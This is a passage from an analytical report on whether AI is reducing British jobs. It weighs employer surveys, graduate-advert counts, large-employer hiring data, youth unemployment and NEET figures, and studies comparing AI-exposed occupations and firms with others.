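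The Open University's figure is therefore the safer estimate of how many employers have recruited fewer beginners partly because of AI. It could still be too low if firms that automate junior work leave vacant posts unfilled without thinking of this as a cut.

### Cuts that firms expect to make

In October 2026 the accountancy firm Deloitte reported that 52% of finance chiefs expected AI to reduce headcount. The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026), a Bloomberg story, presents this as a forecast for British firms over the next year, but Deloitte surveyed only 66 people, 37 of whom worked for companies in the FTSE 100 or FTSE 250, the main indexes of large listed firms.

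The 52% figure represents about 34 of 66 finance chiefs. Even if the 66 were a random sample, the margin of error would be roughly 12 points either way, so even "more than half" is uncertain. The published result also doesn't show how many jobs they expected to go. The finding that 67% had achieved just a quarter of the changes they ultimately expected from AI may be more informative. If their estimates are right, past job losses are a poor guide to later ones at these companies.

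In the British panel, Yotzov and colleagues found that executives expected AI to lower employment at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, ten times the effect they reported for the previous three. Across 30 million employees, that would be 420,000 jobs, or 140,000 a year. Wholesalers and retailers expected the largest fall, of 2%. When the researchers asked the same question in early 2025, the average expected fall was 0.8%, so expectations worsened within a year.

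Some of the British executives who expected a fall also said how it would happen. They expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more existing staff leaving. This agrees well with the bank's British results, which also emphasised weak hiring and unfilled posts. Weak hiring is bad news for anyone looking for a first job, even if the total reductions turn out to be small.

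| Survey | Past effect of AI | Expected effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues, British firms | −0.14% of jobs in three years | −1.4% of jobs in three years |
| Bharier and colleagues, smaller British firms using AI | Over 90% saw no change in 12 months | 77% expect no change in 12 months |
| De Lima and colleagues, firms worldwide | Balance of −5 points in 12 months | Balance of −2 points for the next year |
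| Deloitte, British finance chiefs | Not published | 52% expect lower headcount |

The smaller British firms had become less certain as well as more pessimistic. Fewer expected no change than had seen none, because more expected cuts, more expected increases and more didn't know. Among firms planning to train staff in AI, 14% expected cuts, compared with 4% of those with no such plans. Bharier and colleagues call this pattern "replace and train".

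The worldwide S&P survey is an exception, since its respondents expected a milder effect in the coming year than in the past one. Large companies in that survey expected a much worse effect, with a balance of −13 points, while small and medium-sized firms expected slight gains. The finance chiefs Deloitte surveyed mostly work for large companies, the group most likely to expect cuts.

These answers are expectations and should not be counted as jobs already lost. Plans for AI depend on whether the software works, and executives can easily be too optimistic or too pessimistic about that. American employees who answered the same questions as the executives thought AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while American executives expected a fall of 1.2%.

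### Is AI an excuse?

A firm that cuts jobs because sales are poor has a reason to blame AI, since investors may prefer to hear that the firm is becoming more efficient than that customers are buying less. If many firms blame AI for such cuts, their statements will exaggerate its effect on jobs.

*Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026), by the economic consultancy Oxford Economics, gives two reasons for doubt. The consultancy found that more firms were attributing job losses to AI but cited traditional causes far more often. It also argues that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, productivity growth should be speeding up, and in general it was not.

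The first reason is good evidence that AI accounts for a small share of layoffs, but weaker evidence that firms are being dishonest. If AI were a convenient excuse, one might expect more firms to use it, but most of those cutting jobs gave more ordinary explanations. Layoffs are also only part of the job losses. Over half of the lost posts in the bank's first survey were left unfilled, and companies rarely have to explain publicly why they didn't advertise a job.

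The productivity argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone being honest. A firm that produces the same output with 8% fewer workers has raised output per worker by 8.7%, since 1 ÷ 0.92 is 1.087. If AI had done this across the economy, the jump in national productivity would be obvious. A firm that shrinks because demand has fallen also produces less, so its productivity may not rise.

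The test can detect only large effects. If heavy users of AI employ 3.5% of workers and each raised output per worker by 8.7%, national output per worker would rise by about 0.3%, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. Oxford Economics published its briefing in January 2026 and accepted that the situation could change quickly. Its evidence suggests that AI had not replaced workers on a mass scale by then, but does not rule out substantial job losses at a small number of firms.

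Executives also have less reason to make excuses in a survey than in an announcement to shareholders, at least if nobody publishes their answers by name. Members of Britain's Decision Maker Panel don't seem to have used AI as an excuse, since 89% reported that it had made no difference to their staff numbers. They were readier to blame tax. Some firms reported that they had reduced employment because of the rise in the minimum wage, and a larger share had done so because of the April 2025 rise in employer National Insurance.

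Honest mistakes are a more likely problem in the bank's survey than companies deliberately using AI as an excuse. If a company adopts AI and freezes recruitment in the same year, its finance director may link the two when asked specifically about AI. Such mistakes would inflate the figures as much as deliberate excuses would, and the bank's results can't distinguish between them.

Sometimes a tax rise and new software may jointly cause a cut in junior jobs. A retailer whose payroll bill goes up because of the tax may buy software it would otherwise have ignored, and then stop replacing junior office staff because the software means it no longer has to fill their posts. The retailer could truthfully name either the tax rise or the software as the cause.

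## What has happened to graduate and entry-level hiring in Britain?

Graduate and entry-level jobs in Britain became harder to get between 2024 and 2026, but the main measures differ widely on how much harder. Online adverts for graduate jobs were down over 40% in the summer of 2026 from a year before. Large employers cut graduate hiring by 8% in 2025 and then held it roughly level. Among 2023/24 graduates who were working 15 months after finishing university, the share in professional-level jobs was only one percentage point lower than in the previous cohort. Unemployment among people under 25 reached an 11-year high.

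Much of the disagreement arises because organisations count different things, such as job adverts, hires, graduates' survey answers or young people without work. An employer can stop advertising a post and still fill it, and a graduate who misses out on a training scheme may find a professional job elsewhere. The measures could therefore differ even if all were accurate.

### Adverts for graduate jobs

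The most quoted figure comes from Adzuna, a website that collects job adverts from across the internet. Adzuna counted 8,383 graduate vacancies in July 2026, the lowest number since 2016 and 45% fewer than a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Graduate Job Vacancies Plunge to 8,383, Reaching a Ten-Year Low* (2026). This implies that there were about 15,200 in July 2025. By September 2026 the count was down to 7,826, a fall of 43% in a year and again the lowest since 2016.

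The annual fall in graduate adverts was slightly smaller in September than in July, but this doesn't mean the market was improving. Adverts had also dropped between July and September 2025, to about 13,700, so the September comparison starts from a lower base.

Wonkhe's *Are graduates facing the worst jobs market on record?*, by the higher education site's deputy editor, David Kernohan, explains that Adzuna uses each advert's title, description and other data to pick out jobs that are aimed at graduates or require a degree. The 8,383 is the average number of these jobs on Adzuna per day in July, not the total that employers advertised over the month.

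A daily average depends partly on how long adverts stay up. If every graduate advert had stayed online for 30 days in July 2025 but only 16 or 17 days in July 2026, the average would have fallen by about 45% even if employers had advertised the same number of jobs. There is no evidence of a change that large, but a recruiter who receives hundreds of applications in the first week has a good reason to close an advert early.

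Adzuna's graduate category is also narrow. The Global Recruiter's *Graduate Vacancies Hit Low in Adzuna Report* (2026) gives a total of 791,490 vacancies on the site in July, so graduate jobs made up about 1% of them. Many graduates go into jobs that Adzuna classes as something else. Official records that link education to tax data show that hospitals and primary schools were the two most common industries for graduates a year after they finished, followed by temporary employment agencies.

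Wonkhe reports that Adzuna had 16,389 adverts for hospital nurses in July, almost twice as many as in its whole graduate category. The article also lists 187,672 teaching posts. That would be nearly a quarter of all vacancies on the site, so the figure probably wasn't counted in the same way as the total.

The 45% fall could still be accurate. Adzuna can use a narrow category to track change over time as long as employers keep describing and advertising their jobs in the same way, but organisations that represent graduate recruiters doubt that employers have done so.

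### Hiring by large employers

The Institute of Student Employers (ISE), a membership body for organisations that recruit students and graduates, asks its members how many people they hired. ISE's *Student Recruitment Survey 2025* (2025) covers 155 employers, who made more than 31,000 student hires in the 2024/25 recruitment cycle.

According to ISE (2025), graduate hiring fell by 8% from the year before. This was its first fall since the pandemic in 2020, when it dropped by 12%. Apprentice hiring rose by 8%, and hiring across the two groups fell by 5%. These figures imply that graduates made up about four-fifths of the total, so the extra apprentice jobs offset only about a quarter of the lost graduate jobs.

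*Three key trends in graduate recruitment this year* (Tyler, 2025) reports that 42% of ISE's members reduced their graduate hiring and 25% kept it at the same level. Most of the others presumably increased it.

Unlike the typical British employer, most ISE members are large and pay the apprenticeship levy, a charge on big payrolls that firms can use to fund apprentice training. Their apprentice hiring grew 8%, while apprenticeship starts among 19- to 24-year-olds rose just 0.6% in government data. ISE also cites recruitment industry figures in which hiring of all kinds fell 13% in a year, so graduate recruitment at its members held up slightly better than the wider market.

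*What's the outlook for student employment in 2026* (Isherwood, 2026) reported that members expected student vacancies to fall by a further 7% in 2026. In October, ISE (2026) announced that graduate jobs had instead "stabilised". That implies a change close to zero, which would leave graduate hiring still about 8% below its 2024 level.

The 2026 survey again covered 155 employers, and ISE gives a total of 31,577 hires and work experience placements, much like the year before. These figures can't be used to calculate a more exact growth rate, because different members may have replied and the total combines permanent jobs with short placements.

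High Fliers, a research company that tracks graduate recruitment at Britain's largest organisations, found a deeper decline. HRreview's *Graduate jobs fall sharply as hiring hits lowest level in 13 years* reports its finding that leading employers' intake fell by almost a quarter over three years, to the lowest level since 2013. That is about 9% a year, close to ISE's figure for 2025. But ISE recorded no fall in the two years before that, so the two organisations seem to disagree about when the decline began, probably because they surveyed different employers.

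Martin Birchall, who runs High Fliers, says that three years of reduced hiring have created a backlog of graduates still looking for work. A backlog can make the market worse for applicants even when hiring is stable. If 100 people graduate each year and employers offer 75 suitable jobs a year, 100 people compete for them in the first year, 125 in the second and 150 in the third. The chance of getting a job falls from three in four to one in two.

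### Applications and internships

Employers in ISE's survey received an average of 38 applications per graduate vacancy in 2002/03 and 86 in 2022/23. The average then jumped to about 140 and has stayed there for three years, reaching 141 in 2026. Apprenticeships averaged 96 applications per vacancy in 2026, up from 89 in 2025.

These averages exaggerate how much harder it has become to find a job. Suppose 100 graduates are competing for 50 jobs. If each applies for 20, employers receive 40 applications per job. If each applies for all 50, employers receive 100 per job, but half the graduates still get a job. ISE attributes the increase partly to one-click applications on LinkedIn, and says that many employers have also dropped their minimum A-level grades.

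The averages also don't match the survey's totals. In 2025 employers reported 1.8 million applications and 31,000 hires, or about 58 applications per hire, but the published average was higher than that for every type of post. ISE may have averaged the ratios across employers, so a firm with five places counted as much as one with 500. Or some members may have reported their hires but not their applications. Either way, 141 applications per job doesn't mean a typical applicant has a one in 141 chance.

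Competition for internships has also increased. ISE (2025) found that employers received 101 applications per internship in 2025, up 16% in a year. Times Higher Education's *Employers cut student work experience roles as demand rises* (2026) reports that internship applications rose by another 27% in 2026, while employers cut the number of internships and placements. Since 77% of employers told ISE that former interns were better prepared for work, students who can't get an internship may look less attractive to recruiters a year or two later, even if the number of graduate jobs hasn't changed.

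Some graduates are also applying for jobs meant for younger people. The ISE found that graduate applications for roles aimed at 16- to 18-year-olds had risen by 62% (Brooks, 2026, *Graduates apply for school-leavers jobs as hiring dries up*). A shortage of graduate jobs can therefore mean more competition for school leavers, even where the number of jobs for them is growing.

### Why adverts fell so much more than hires

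The gap between Adzuna's figures and ISE's has widened over two years. Job sites had already reported falls of around a third in graduate adverts in 2025. If those falls are comparable with the 45% fall that followed, adverts in mid-2026 were at about 37% of their level two years earlier. Graduate hiring by ISE's members was at about 92% of its level two years earlier.

Stephen Isherwood, ISE's joint chief executive, responded to the July figure the day after Adzuna released it. In ISE (2026), Isherwood calls the fall "clearly concerning" but warns against treating it as a 45% fall in opportunities for graduates. Employers don't label every job that a graduate could do as a graduate vacancy. They may also advertise less often because they already get so many applications, or they may find candidates directly through sites such as LinkedIn.

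ISE also said in 2025 that many employers may have removed the word "graduate" from job descriptions to attract a wider range of people. If a company renames its "graduate analyst" post "junior analyst" and no longer asks for a degree, Adzuna's graduate count falls by one, though the company may well hire the same person. A careers specialist quoted in ISE's *Have graduate jobs really nosedived* said recruiters are also approaching more candidates before advertising.

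These explanations are plausible, but Isherwood doesn't estimate how much of the fall they account for. They could explain all of it only if employers had relabelled or stopped advertising nearly half of their graduate jobs within a year. Recruitment habits rarely change that fast, so at least part of the fall is probably real.

ISE's own figures could easily miss a real fall in graduate hiring, because they cover so few graduates. Isherwood, quoted in Greaves (2026), in *What do graduates do?*, says that over 300,000 students graduate each year. Even if all 31,577 hires and placements in the 2026 survey had been graduate jobs, they would have employed only about a tenth of those graduates. Most of the rest look for work at smaller firms, in the public sector or in less formal roles at large companies.

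Large employers also need fewer adverts per hire. A bank can fill 200 training-scheme places with one advert, while an architect's practice needs one advert to hire a single graduate. Counts of job-board adverts therefore overstate small employers' share of hiring. The invented figures below show how this could combine with a change in labels.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
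| Graduates hired by large employers | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Graduates hired by smaller employers | 8,000 | 6,400 | −20 |
| All graduates hired | 10,000 | 8,400 | −16 |
| Graduate adverts from large employers | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Graduate adverts from smaller employers | 8,000 | 4,267 | −47 |
| All graduate adverts | 8,300 | 4,567 | −45 |

In this example, smaller employers hire a fifth fewer graduates and remove the graduate label from a third of the jobs that remain. Adverts fall by 45%, large employers' hiring doesn't change, and the true fall in graduate hiring is 16%. Other assumptions would give different figures, but Adzuna and ISE could both be right without extreme assumptions.

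The two sets of figures also cover different periods. ISE's 2026 results are for the 2025/26 recruitment cycle, while many of the jobs on Adzuna in July and September 2026 will have been for the next one. If the drop in adverts was an early sign of cuts at large employers, it would not appear in ISE's figures until the 2027 survey.

The fall in graduate hiring was probably well below 45%, but larger than the recent figures from ISE's members suggest. Neither organisation's data can narrow it down much further.

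### Where graduates end up

The official Graduate Outcomes survey avoids the problem of adverts and labels by asking graduates what they are doing. The Higher Education Statistics Agency (HESA) contacts them about 15 months after they finish their courses. The latest results cover those who finished in the 2023/24 academic year.

Greaves gives results for British students who had completed a first degree, while Times Higher Education's *Drop in graduate employment ‘a cooling, not a collapse’* (2026) gives HESA's figures for a wider group that includes postgraduates. The previous cohort's results are in brackets.

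| | UK first-degree graduates | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 181,965 | 353,755 |
| Unemployed (%) | 6.8 (6.2) | 7 (6) |
| In professional-level or high-skilled work, as a share of those working (%) | 70.9 (71.9) | 75 (76) |

Both sets of results show a small decline. Charlie Ball, who leads labour market research at Jisc, HESA's parent organisation, writes in *The graduate jobs market isn't collapsing* (2026) that a recession would probably bring unemployment of around 8% or more. Ball also notes that the share in professional-level work fell much further in the previous year's results. The current pessimism may therefore be a delayed reaction to a downturn that began in 2024.

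The 70.9% is the share of employed graduates who had a professional-level job. About 79% of first-degree respondents were working, including those who combined work with study, so roughly 56% of all respondents had a professional-level job. The 70.9% figure could also hold steady during a downturn if graduates who would otherwise have taken lower-level jobs became unemployed, because the calculation excludes unemployed graduates.

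The HESA survey also doesn't measure how hard it was to find work. A graduate who started a professional job after 14 months of searching counts the same as one who had an offer before finishing university. In a separate Jisc poll of 5,000 recent graduates, one in five had applied for more than 100 jobs. Only about 35% of those eligible completed the HESA survey, and the results could be too favourable if graduates with good jobs were more willing to answer.

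These results don't answer Adzuna's count of job adverts, mainly because of their timing. The 2023/24 graduates replied at the end of 2025, more than half a year before the count reached its July low. People who graduated in summer 2026 were entering a different market, and HESA won't survey them until late 2027.

### Unemployment among young people

News reports have quoted youth unemployment rates for two different age groups, both of which include people of all education levels. The rate of 13.7% for September to November 2025, which Bloomberg quoted alongside Morgan Stanley's survey, almost certainly refers to people aged 18 to 24. *Youth unemployment soars. How to get young people into work?* (Elton, 2026) gives a rate of 16.1% for people aged 16 to 24 in October to December, from official figures released in February.

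Those two three-month periods share October and November, so a rise from 13.7% to 16.1% within one age group would require its unemployment rate to be about seven percentage points higher in December than in September, which is not believable. Comparing the 13.7% with later figures for 16- to 24-year-olds would therefore greatly exaggerate the increase.

On the wider definition, the unemployment rate for young people was 16.4% in May to July 2026. Brooks takes this figure from the House of Commons Library and describes it as an 11-year high and a "2.1% increase" on the year before, which presumably means a rise of 2.1 percentage points from 14.3%. The Institute for Employment Studies' *Labour Market Statistics, September 2026* (2026) gives the overall unemployment rate for the same months as 4.9%, less than a third of the rate for young people.

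The youth unemployment rate is a share of young people who are working or looking for work, not of everyone in the age group. Full-time students without a job count as unemployed if they are looking for part-time work, but the rate excludes anyone who has stopped looking. It can also rise because more people start looking for work, even if employers are hiring as many as before.

Jobs in shops and hospitality matter most to many of these young people. Helen Gray, chief economist at the Learning and Work Institute, a research organisation, says the two sectors lost 140,000 jobs in a year (Vigar, 2026, *Labour Market Briefing*). The figure covers workers of all ages and doesn't separate out entry-level jobs, but it shows a decline in the kind of work that Adzuna's and ISE's graduate figures leave out.

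### Young people outside work and education

The ONS's *Young people not in education, employment or training (NEET), UK* (2026) covers people aged 16 to 24. Unlike the unemployment rate, the NEET figure excludes students and includes people who aren't looking for work.

| | NEET, aged 16 to 24 | Share of age group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2026 | 981,000 | 13.0 |
| July to September 2026 | 959,000 | 12.7 |

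The earlier total of 981,000 was 30,000 lower than in January to March, when it was just over a million (EconoTimes, *ONS Estimates 981,000 UK Young People Are Outside Work, Education and Training*, 2026). The later total of 959,000 was still 17,000 higher than a year before (EconoTimes, *UK Youth NEET Count Falls to 959,000 as Inactivity Nears Record*, 2026). These are survey estimates, and changes of this size could be partly due to chance.

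The number of NEETs rose much less than youth unemployment did. More than four million people aged 16 to 24 are in the labour force, so a rise of 2.1 percentage points in their unemployment rate means at least 80,000 more unemployed. The NEET total for April to June was only 30,000 higher than a year earlier. Students looking for work may account for some of the difference, as may people who were already NEET and started looking for a job.

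The Milburn Review, an inquiry into young people and work, published its final report in November 2026. It proposed cutting the NEET rate to 5% within ten years through a local Youth Opportunity Service and guarantees of support and a place in work, education or training. But it estimated that its reforms, even if fully implemented, would probably reduce the rate only to about 6.8% by 2036. At the current population, that is about 510,000 young people, compared with 380,000 at the target rate. Vigar notes that the review expected a weak labour market to limit progress.

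Ball objects to how the review classifies graduates. It counted every graduate as in work, in study or NEET, so those who were travelling or on a gap year counted as NEET. Jisc puts them under "Other", along with smaller numbers who are ill or caring for relatives, which is why its unemployment figure is much lower than readers of the review might expect.

The choice could make a large difference. The main categories that Greaves lists for first-degree graduates add up to about 92%. If the other 8% all belong in "Other", about 15% of these graduates would count as NEET under the review's method, more than twice the 6.8% who are unemployed.

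The review's approach follows the ordinary meaning of NEET and suits a policy meant to bring more young people into work or education. Ball's approach is better for judging whether employers want graduates, because someone spending a year in Australia isn't applying for jobs in Britain. It may still understate the problem slightly, since some graduates go travelling because they couldn't find work.

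### Which measure to use

| Question | Best measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Are employers advertising fewer graduate jobs? | Adzuna | Labels and advertising habits change |
| Are large employers taking on fewer graduates? | ISE and High Fliers | Most graduates work elsewhere |
| Do graduates get professional-level jobs? | Graduate Outcomes | Results arrive about two years after graduation |
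| Are young people who want a job finding one? | Youth unemployment rate | Includes students, leaves out those who have given up |
| How many young people are outside work and education? | NEET figures | Many are not looking for work |

None of these measures counts entry-level hires at small firms, where a large decline would be easiest to miss. Adzuna has the most recent data for someone graduating in 2026, but it is better evidence of which way the market is moving than of how far it has moved.

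None of them shows whether AI or payroll costs were the cause either, because they only count adverts, hires or jobless people. In polls such as the Work Foundation's, employers are at least asked for a reason.

AI could reduce job adverts without replacing any workers. Applicants can use it to send far more applications, and ISE found that 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct by candidates, most commonly the unauthorised use of AI in interviews and online tests. Employers that respond by recruiting former interns or approaching students directly may post fewer adverts and still hire as many graduates as before.

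## Have junior jobs fallen more where AI can do more of the work?

Since 2022, British adverts for the jobs most exposed to AI have fallen further than adverts for other jobs, a relative drop of roughly 15 to 25% depending on which jobs are compared. This is weaker evidence of an AI effect than it looks, because exposed occupations were declining relative to others long before ChatGPT, many had just been through a hiring boom, and most vacancy figures don't separate junior posts from senior ones. The main British study to separate them found a 5.8% fall in junior employment at highly exposed firms. Its author says the cause may be employers' uncertainty about AI rather than AI already doing the work.

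### How researchers score exposure

All British employers have faced a weak economy since 2022, so a fall in junior jobs is not evidence about AI by itself. Researchers can learn more from a comparison. If AI is one of the causes, junior jobs should have shrunk more in occupations and firms where AI can do a lot of the work than in those where it can do little. Economists call the usual method difference-in-differences:

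estimated effect = change in exposed jobs − change in other jobs

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally. The result measures the effect of AI only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without it. Nobody can observe that, so the best available check is whether they moved in parallel before AI arrived.

An occupation's AI exposure is how far AI could do or speed up its tasks. ISE, the employers' body, describes a British measure called the Generative AI Susceptibility Index, which covers 44 work activities from a national survey of workers. An activity counts as exposed if a chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT could cut the time it takes by at least a quarter. The index gives more weight to activities that workers rate as more important in their jobs.

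A hypothetical accounts assistant rates the importance of processing invoices at 5, answering suppliers' emails at 3 and counting stock at 2. A chatbot could speed up the first two activities but not the third, so the exposure score is (5 + 3) ÷ (5 + 3 + 2), or 80%.

Some other indices count a task only if AI can halve the time it takes. The Anthropic Economic Index is based on what people ask Anthropic's model, Claude, to do. *Canaries in the column?* (Schlicht, 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, combined several indices into one score for British occupations. The score matched firms' reported use of AI fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.85 in two business surveys.

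Almost all of these scores are for whole occupations, so a trainee accountant and a partner in the same firm get the same score. Researchers studying junior workers have to add data on age or seniority from another source. The choice of index can also change which workers look exposed. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores jobs by how well an AI system could learn them through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. On this index, entry-level jobs look less exposed, with an average score of 37.0, than mid-level jobs at 42.9, but more exposed than executive jobs at 34.2.

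A simple count of exposed tasks also doesn't show which tasks are exposed. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports on Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey's analysis of job postings in 39 countries. Postings fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many exposed tasks, but equally exposed jobs could fare quite differently. In an interview, Klein Teeselink said that among jobs with the same number of exposed tasks, pay had risen in those where AI could do the easier tasks, relative to those where it could do the harder ones (Singh (2026), in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*).

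### Other causes of a gap

Jobs exposed to AI differ from the rest in other ways too. They are mostly desk jobs, often require a degree, and many are in technology, finance and consultancy. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes the overlap between exposure to AI and sensitivity to the wider economy as a central concern in this research.

The hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 is probably the most serious difficulty. Technology firms and their advisers recruited heavily after the pandemic, and vacancies peaked only months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. An analysis that starts at the peak will show a large fall in the occupations that had boomed most, even if AI had no effect. The invented figures below include no AI effect.

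| Adverts (2019 = 100) | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 | Change since 2022 (%) | Change since 2019 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 100 | 180 | 110 | −39 | +10 |
| Caretakers | 100 | 130 | 97 | −25 | −3 |

Measured from 2022, software adverts fall much further than caretaking adverts. Measured from 2019, they do better.

Deloitte says higher business costs, rising interest rates and a fall in share prices could explain the squeeze on technology jobs and younger workers. Remote work is another possible explanation, since the jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones in which they can use a chatbot.

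Some differences between exposed and other jobs would make AI's effect look smaller, not larger. Rises in the minimum wage and payroll tax fall heavily on shops, pubs and restaurants, where exposure to AI is low. If those costs reduced junior jobs there, the gap between exposed and other jobs would be smaller than AI's true effect. The raw gap could therefore overstate or understate that effect.

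### Bloomberg and the fall in adverts

Bloomberg analysed the ONS's online vacancy figures for its January 2026 story on the Morgan Stanley survey. As Insurance Journal reported, vacancies had fallen by 37% since 2022 in occupations likely to be affected by AI, such as software development and consultancy, and by 26% in other occupations.

For every 100 adverts in 2022, that leaves 63 in the exposed group and 74 in the other. Since 63 ÷ 74 is 0.85, the exposed group fell by about 15% relative to the other. If both groups would have lost 26% without AI, then AI accounts for 11 of the 37 adverts that disappeared from the exposed group, or about 30%.

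Bloomberg also calculated that a fifth of the total fall in vacancies came from some of the industries that AI is most likely to affect, including professional services, administrative services and IT. The total fall was about half a million, so these industries lost around 100,000 vacancies for all reasons combined, and the rest of the economy lost about 400,000.

Other analyses have found gaps of a similar kind. McKinsey's *Not yet productive, already disruptive* compared job adverts in the three months to May 2022 with adverts three years later. *Generative AI* (Egan, 2026), another post on the Bank of England's staff blog, compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth.

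| Analysis | Period | Exposed jobs (%) | Comparison group (%) | Relative fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | 2022 to January 2026 | −37 | −26 (all other jobs) | 15 |
| McKinsey | May 2022 to May 2025 | −38 | −21 (low exposure) | 22 |
| Egan | From mid-2022 | Almost −40 | Less than half as much (lowest fifth) | About 25 |

Bloomberg's gap is the smallest partly because its comparison group includes jobs with middling exposure to AI. When researchers compare only the most and least exposed jobs, they find a wider gap in much the same labour market.

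Schlicht's figures look milder, with falls of 15% in the most exposed third of occupations, 10% in the middle third and 6% in the least exposed. But these are probably average annual rates, because the chart's notes refer to year-on-year changes between 2023 and early 2026. Over three years, falls of 15% and 6% a year compound to 39% and 17%, close to Egan's result. Adverts fell most for customer service jobs, by 23%, and administrative jobs, by 22%.

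Three of the four analyses use the ONS's online job advert data, so they don't independently confirm one another. Egan notes that the ONS still labels its occupational figures experimental.

Job adverts tended to do worse in occupations more exposed to AI, but there was almost no such pattern across industries. In Schlicht's data, the rank correlation between exposure and advert growth was −0.70 across 26 occupational groups, where −1 would mean that adverts did worse at every step up in exposure. Across industries it was +0.08. Schlicht says the industry categories blur the pattern because professional services, for example, includes both accountants and the people who maintain office buildings. That explanation is reasonable, and it means that an analyst who looks only at industries could wrongly conclude that exposure makes no difference.

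### When did exposed jobs begin to fall behind?

For over a decade, adverts for jobs more exposed to AI have grown more slowly than adverts for other jobs. According to PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), the least exposed quarter of British occupations had 2.27 adverts in 2025 for every one in 2012. The most exposed quarter had 0.98, a 57% fall relative to the least exposed quarter.

If AI caused a relative fall of 20% after 2022, exposed jobs would still have lost about 46% relative to the others in the ten years before, or 6% a year. Three more years at that rate would have produced a gap of about 17%, similar to the gaps in the table above. Some of the earlier decline may reflect advertising habits, because building firms and care homes probably moved their adverts online later than banks did. But a change in habits would distort the later comparisons too.

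An estimate that allows for earlier trends is much smaller than the raw gap. Egan cites research by Golo Henseke and colleagues, who found that by mid-2025 job postings in AI-exposed British occupations were 5.5% lower than they would have been had pre-ChatGPT trends continued. That figure depends on which years the researchers use for the trend. Using the boom years would make the later shortfall look too large, and using the previous decade would make it smaller.

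A later Bloomberg analysis undercuts the one the company published in January. Bloomberg Law's *AI Wrongly Blamed for Britain's Job Losses, Analysis Suggests* (2026) reports Bloomberg Economics' finding that vacancies in exposed roles were already falling before ChatGPT came out and dropped further just afterwards, but have risen since the summer of 2024. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) also dates the start of the decline in the United States to before ChatGPT's release.

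The rise since 2024 is hard to explain if AI is simply replacing junior workers. AI systems became far more capable over those two years and many more firms adopted them, so their effect on adverts should have grown. The timing fits the end of a hiring boom better.

Junior adverts could still have fallen where total adverts rose, and none of the advert analyses in the table would detect a shift from junior to senior posts. Fortune (2026), using figures that the job site Indeed gave to Bloomberg, reported in August that British employers were creating jobs for experienced staff with AI skills and cutting back elsewhere. Employers posted about 10% fewer vacancies overall than in January 2025.

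### London

Two days before Bloomberg Law reported those findings, Bloomberg published a much bleaker account of London's job market, *AI Turns Coders, Lawyers and Analysts Into Ghosts of London's Past* (Anghel, 2026), based on adverts on the job site Adzuna. A search for "finance analyst" in London found about 80 vacancies, compared with more than 350 four years earlier. Adverts for corporate lawyers, software developers, management consultants and digital marketing managers had also fallen from the hundreds to below 100. White-collar sectors accounted for a quarter of London vacancies, down from almost half in 2022.

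London had nearly as many white-collar vacancies as other vacancies in 2022, but only one for every three others by 2026. The ratio fell by almost two-thirds, several times more than any of the national gaps. London's economy may have changed more than the rest of the country's because so many of its jobs are in finance and consultancy. Changes in job titles may also have lowered the counts for particular jobs, as with graduate adverts.

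The two Bloomberg accounts don't necessarily conflict. Anghel compared 2022 with 2026, so a steep fall up to 2024 followed by a partial recovery would fit both. They differ more on the cause. Anghel's evidence that AI was responsible comes mainly from recruiters and executives. For example, hedge funds that used to hire three junior analysts to read company filings now need only one person to oversee an AI model. The article also cites Standard Chartered's plans to cut about 8,000 roles, but the bank operates mostly outside Britain.

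Anghel did not compare London's white-collar vacancies before ChatGPT with those after it, so the figures can't separate the effect of AI from that of the end of the boom. Koopman (2026) reported in *'AI is not killing all these jobs'* that hiring had fallen faster in London than in any other major British city, but that the head of LinkedIn in Britain did not consider AI the main cause.

New graduates did better in London than the adverts suggest. Ball, writing about the Graduate Outcomes survey, lists London first among the local labour markets where graduate recruitment grew most in a year, followed by Birmingham and Manchester. Those graduates answered the survey at the end of 2025, before some of the fall in adverts, and many would have got their jobs through training schemes that need few adverts. Still, if AI were rapidly removing junior jobs from London offices, one would expect London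 to be near the bottom of that list.

### The King's College London paper

The most detailed British evidence on junior jobs comes from *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, a working paper by Klein Teeselink (2025), an economist at King's College London. It covers British firms and occupations from 2021 to 2025 and uses millions of job postings and LinkedIn profiles (Vickers, in *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?*). The data contained about 75 million "employment spells", or periods that one person spent in one job (Serôdio, in *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story*).

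Klein Teeselink scored each firm by averaging its employees' occupational exposure to AI. A firm of mostly programmers would score high and a building firm low. He then compared more and less exposed firms before and after the release of ChatGPT, and did the same for occupations. He told Singh that staff numbers, new openings and pay had followed very similar trends across the groups until the release, and then gradually diverged.

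| Outcome at highly exposed firms | Change relative to less exposed firms |
|---|---|
| Total employment | −4.5% |
| Junior employment | −5.8% |
| Likelihood of posting new vacancies | −16.3 percentage points |

Vickers reports that listings for technical roles such as software engineers and data analysts fell most sharply, while listings for sales representatives and similar customer-facing jobs rose slightly. Firms more and less exposed to AI diverged only in well-paid industries and occupations.

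These figures compare more exposed firms with less exposed ones, so a 4.5% fall doesn't necessarily mean that the more exposed firms shrank. The method would produce the same figure if they grew by 1.2% while less exposed firms grew by 6%.

The size of the effect at an ordinary firm is also uncertain. Serôdio describes the 4.5% as the result for "maximally exposed" firms 18 months after ChatGPT's release. If it compares a hypothetical firm at the top of the exposure scale with one at the bottom, most real firms would differ by less. Firms scoring 0.6 and 0.2, for example, would differ by 0.4 × 4.5%, or about 1.8%.

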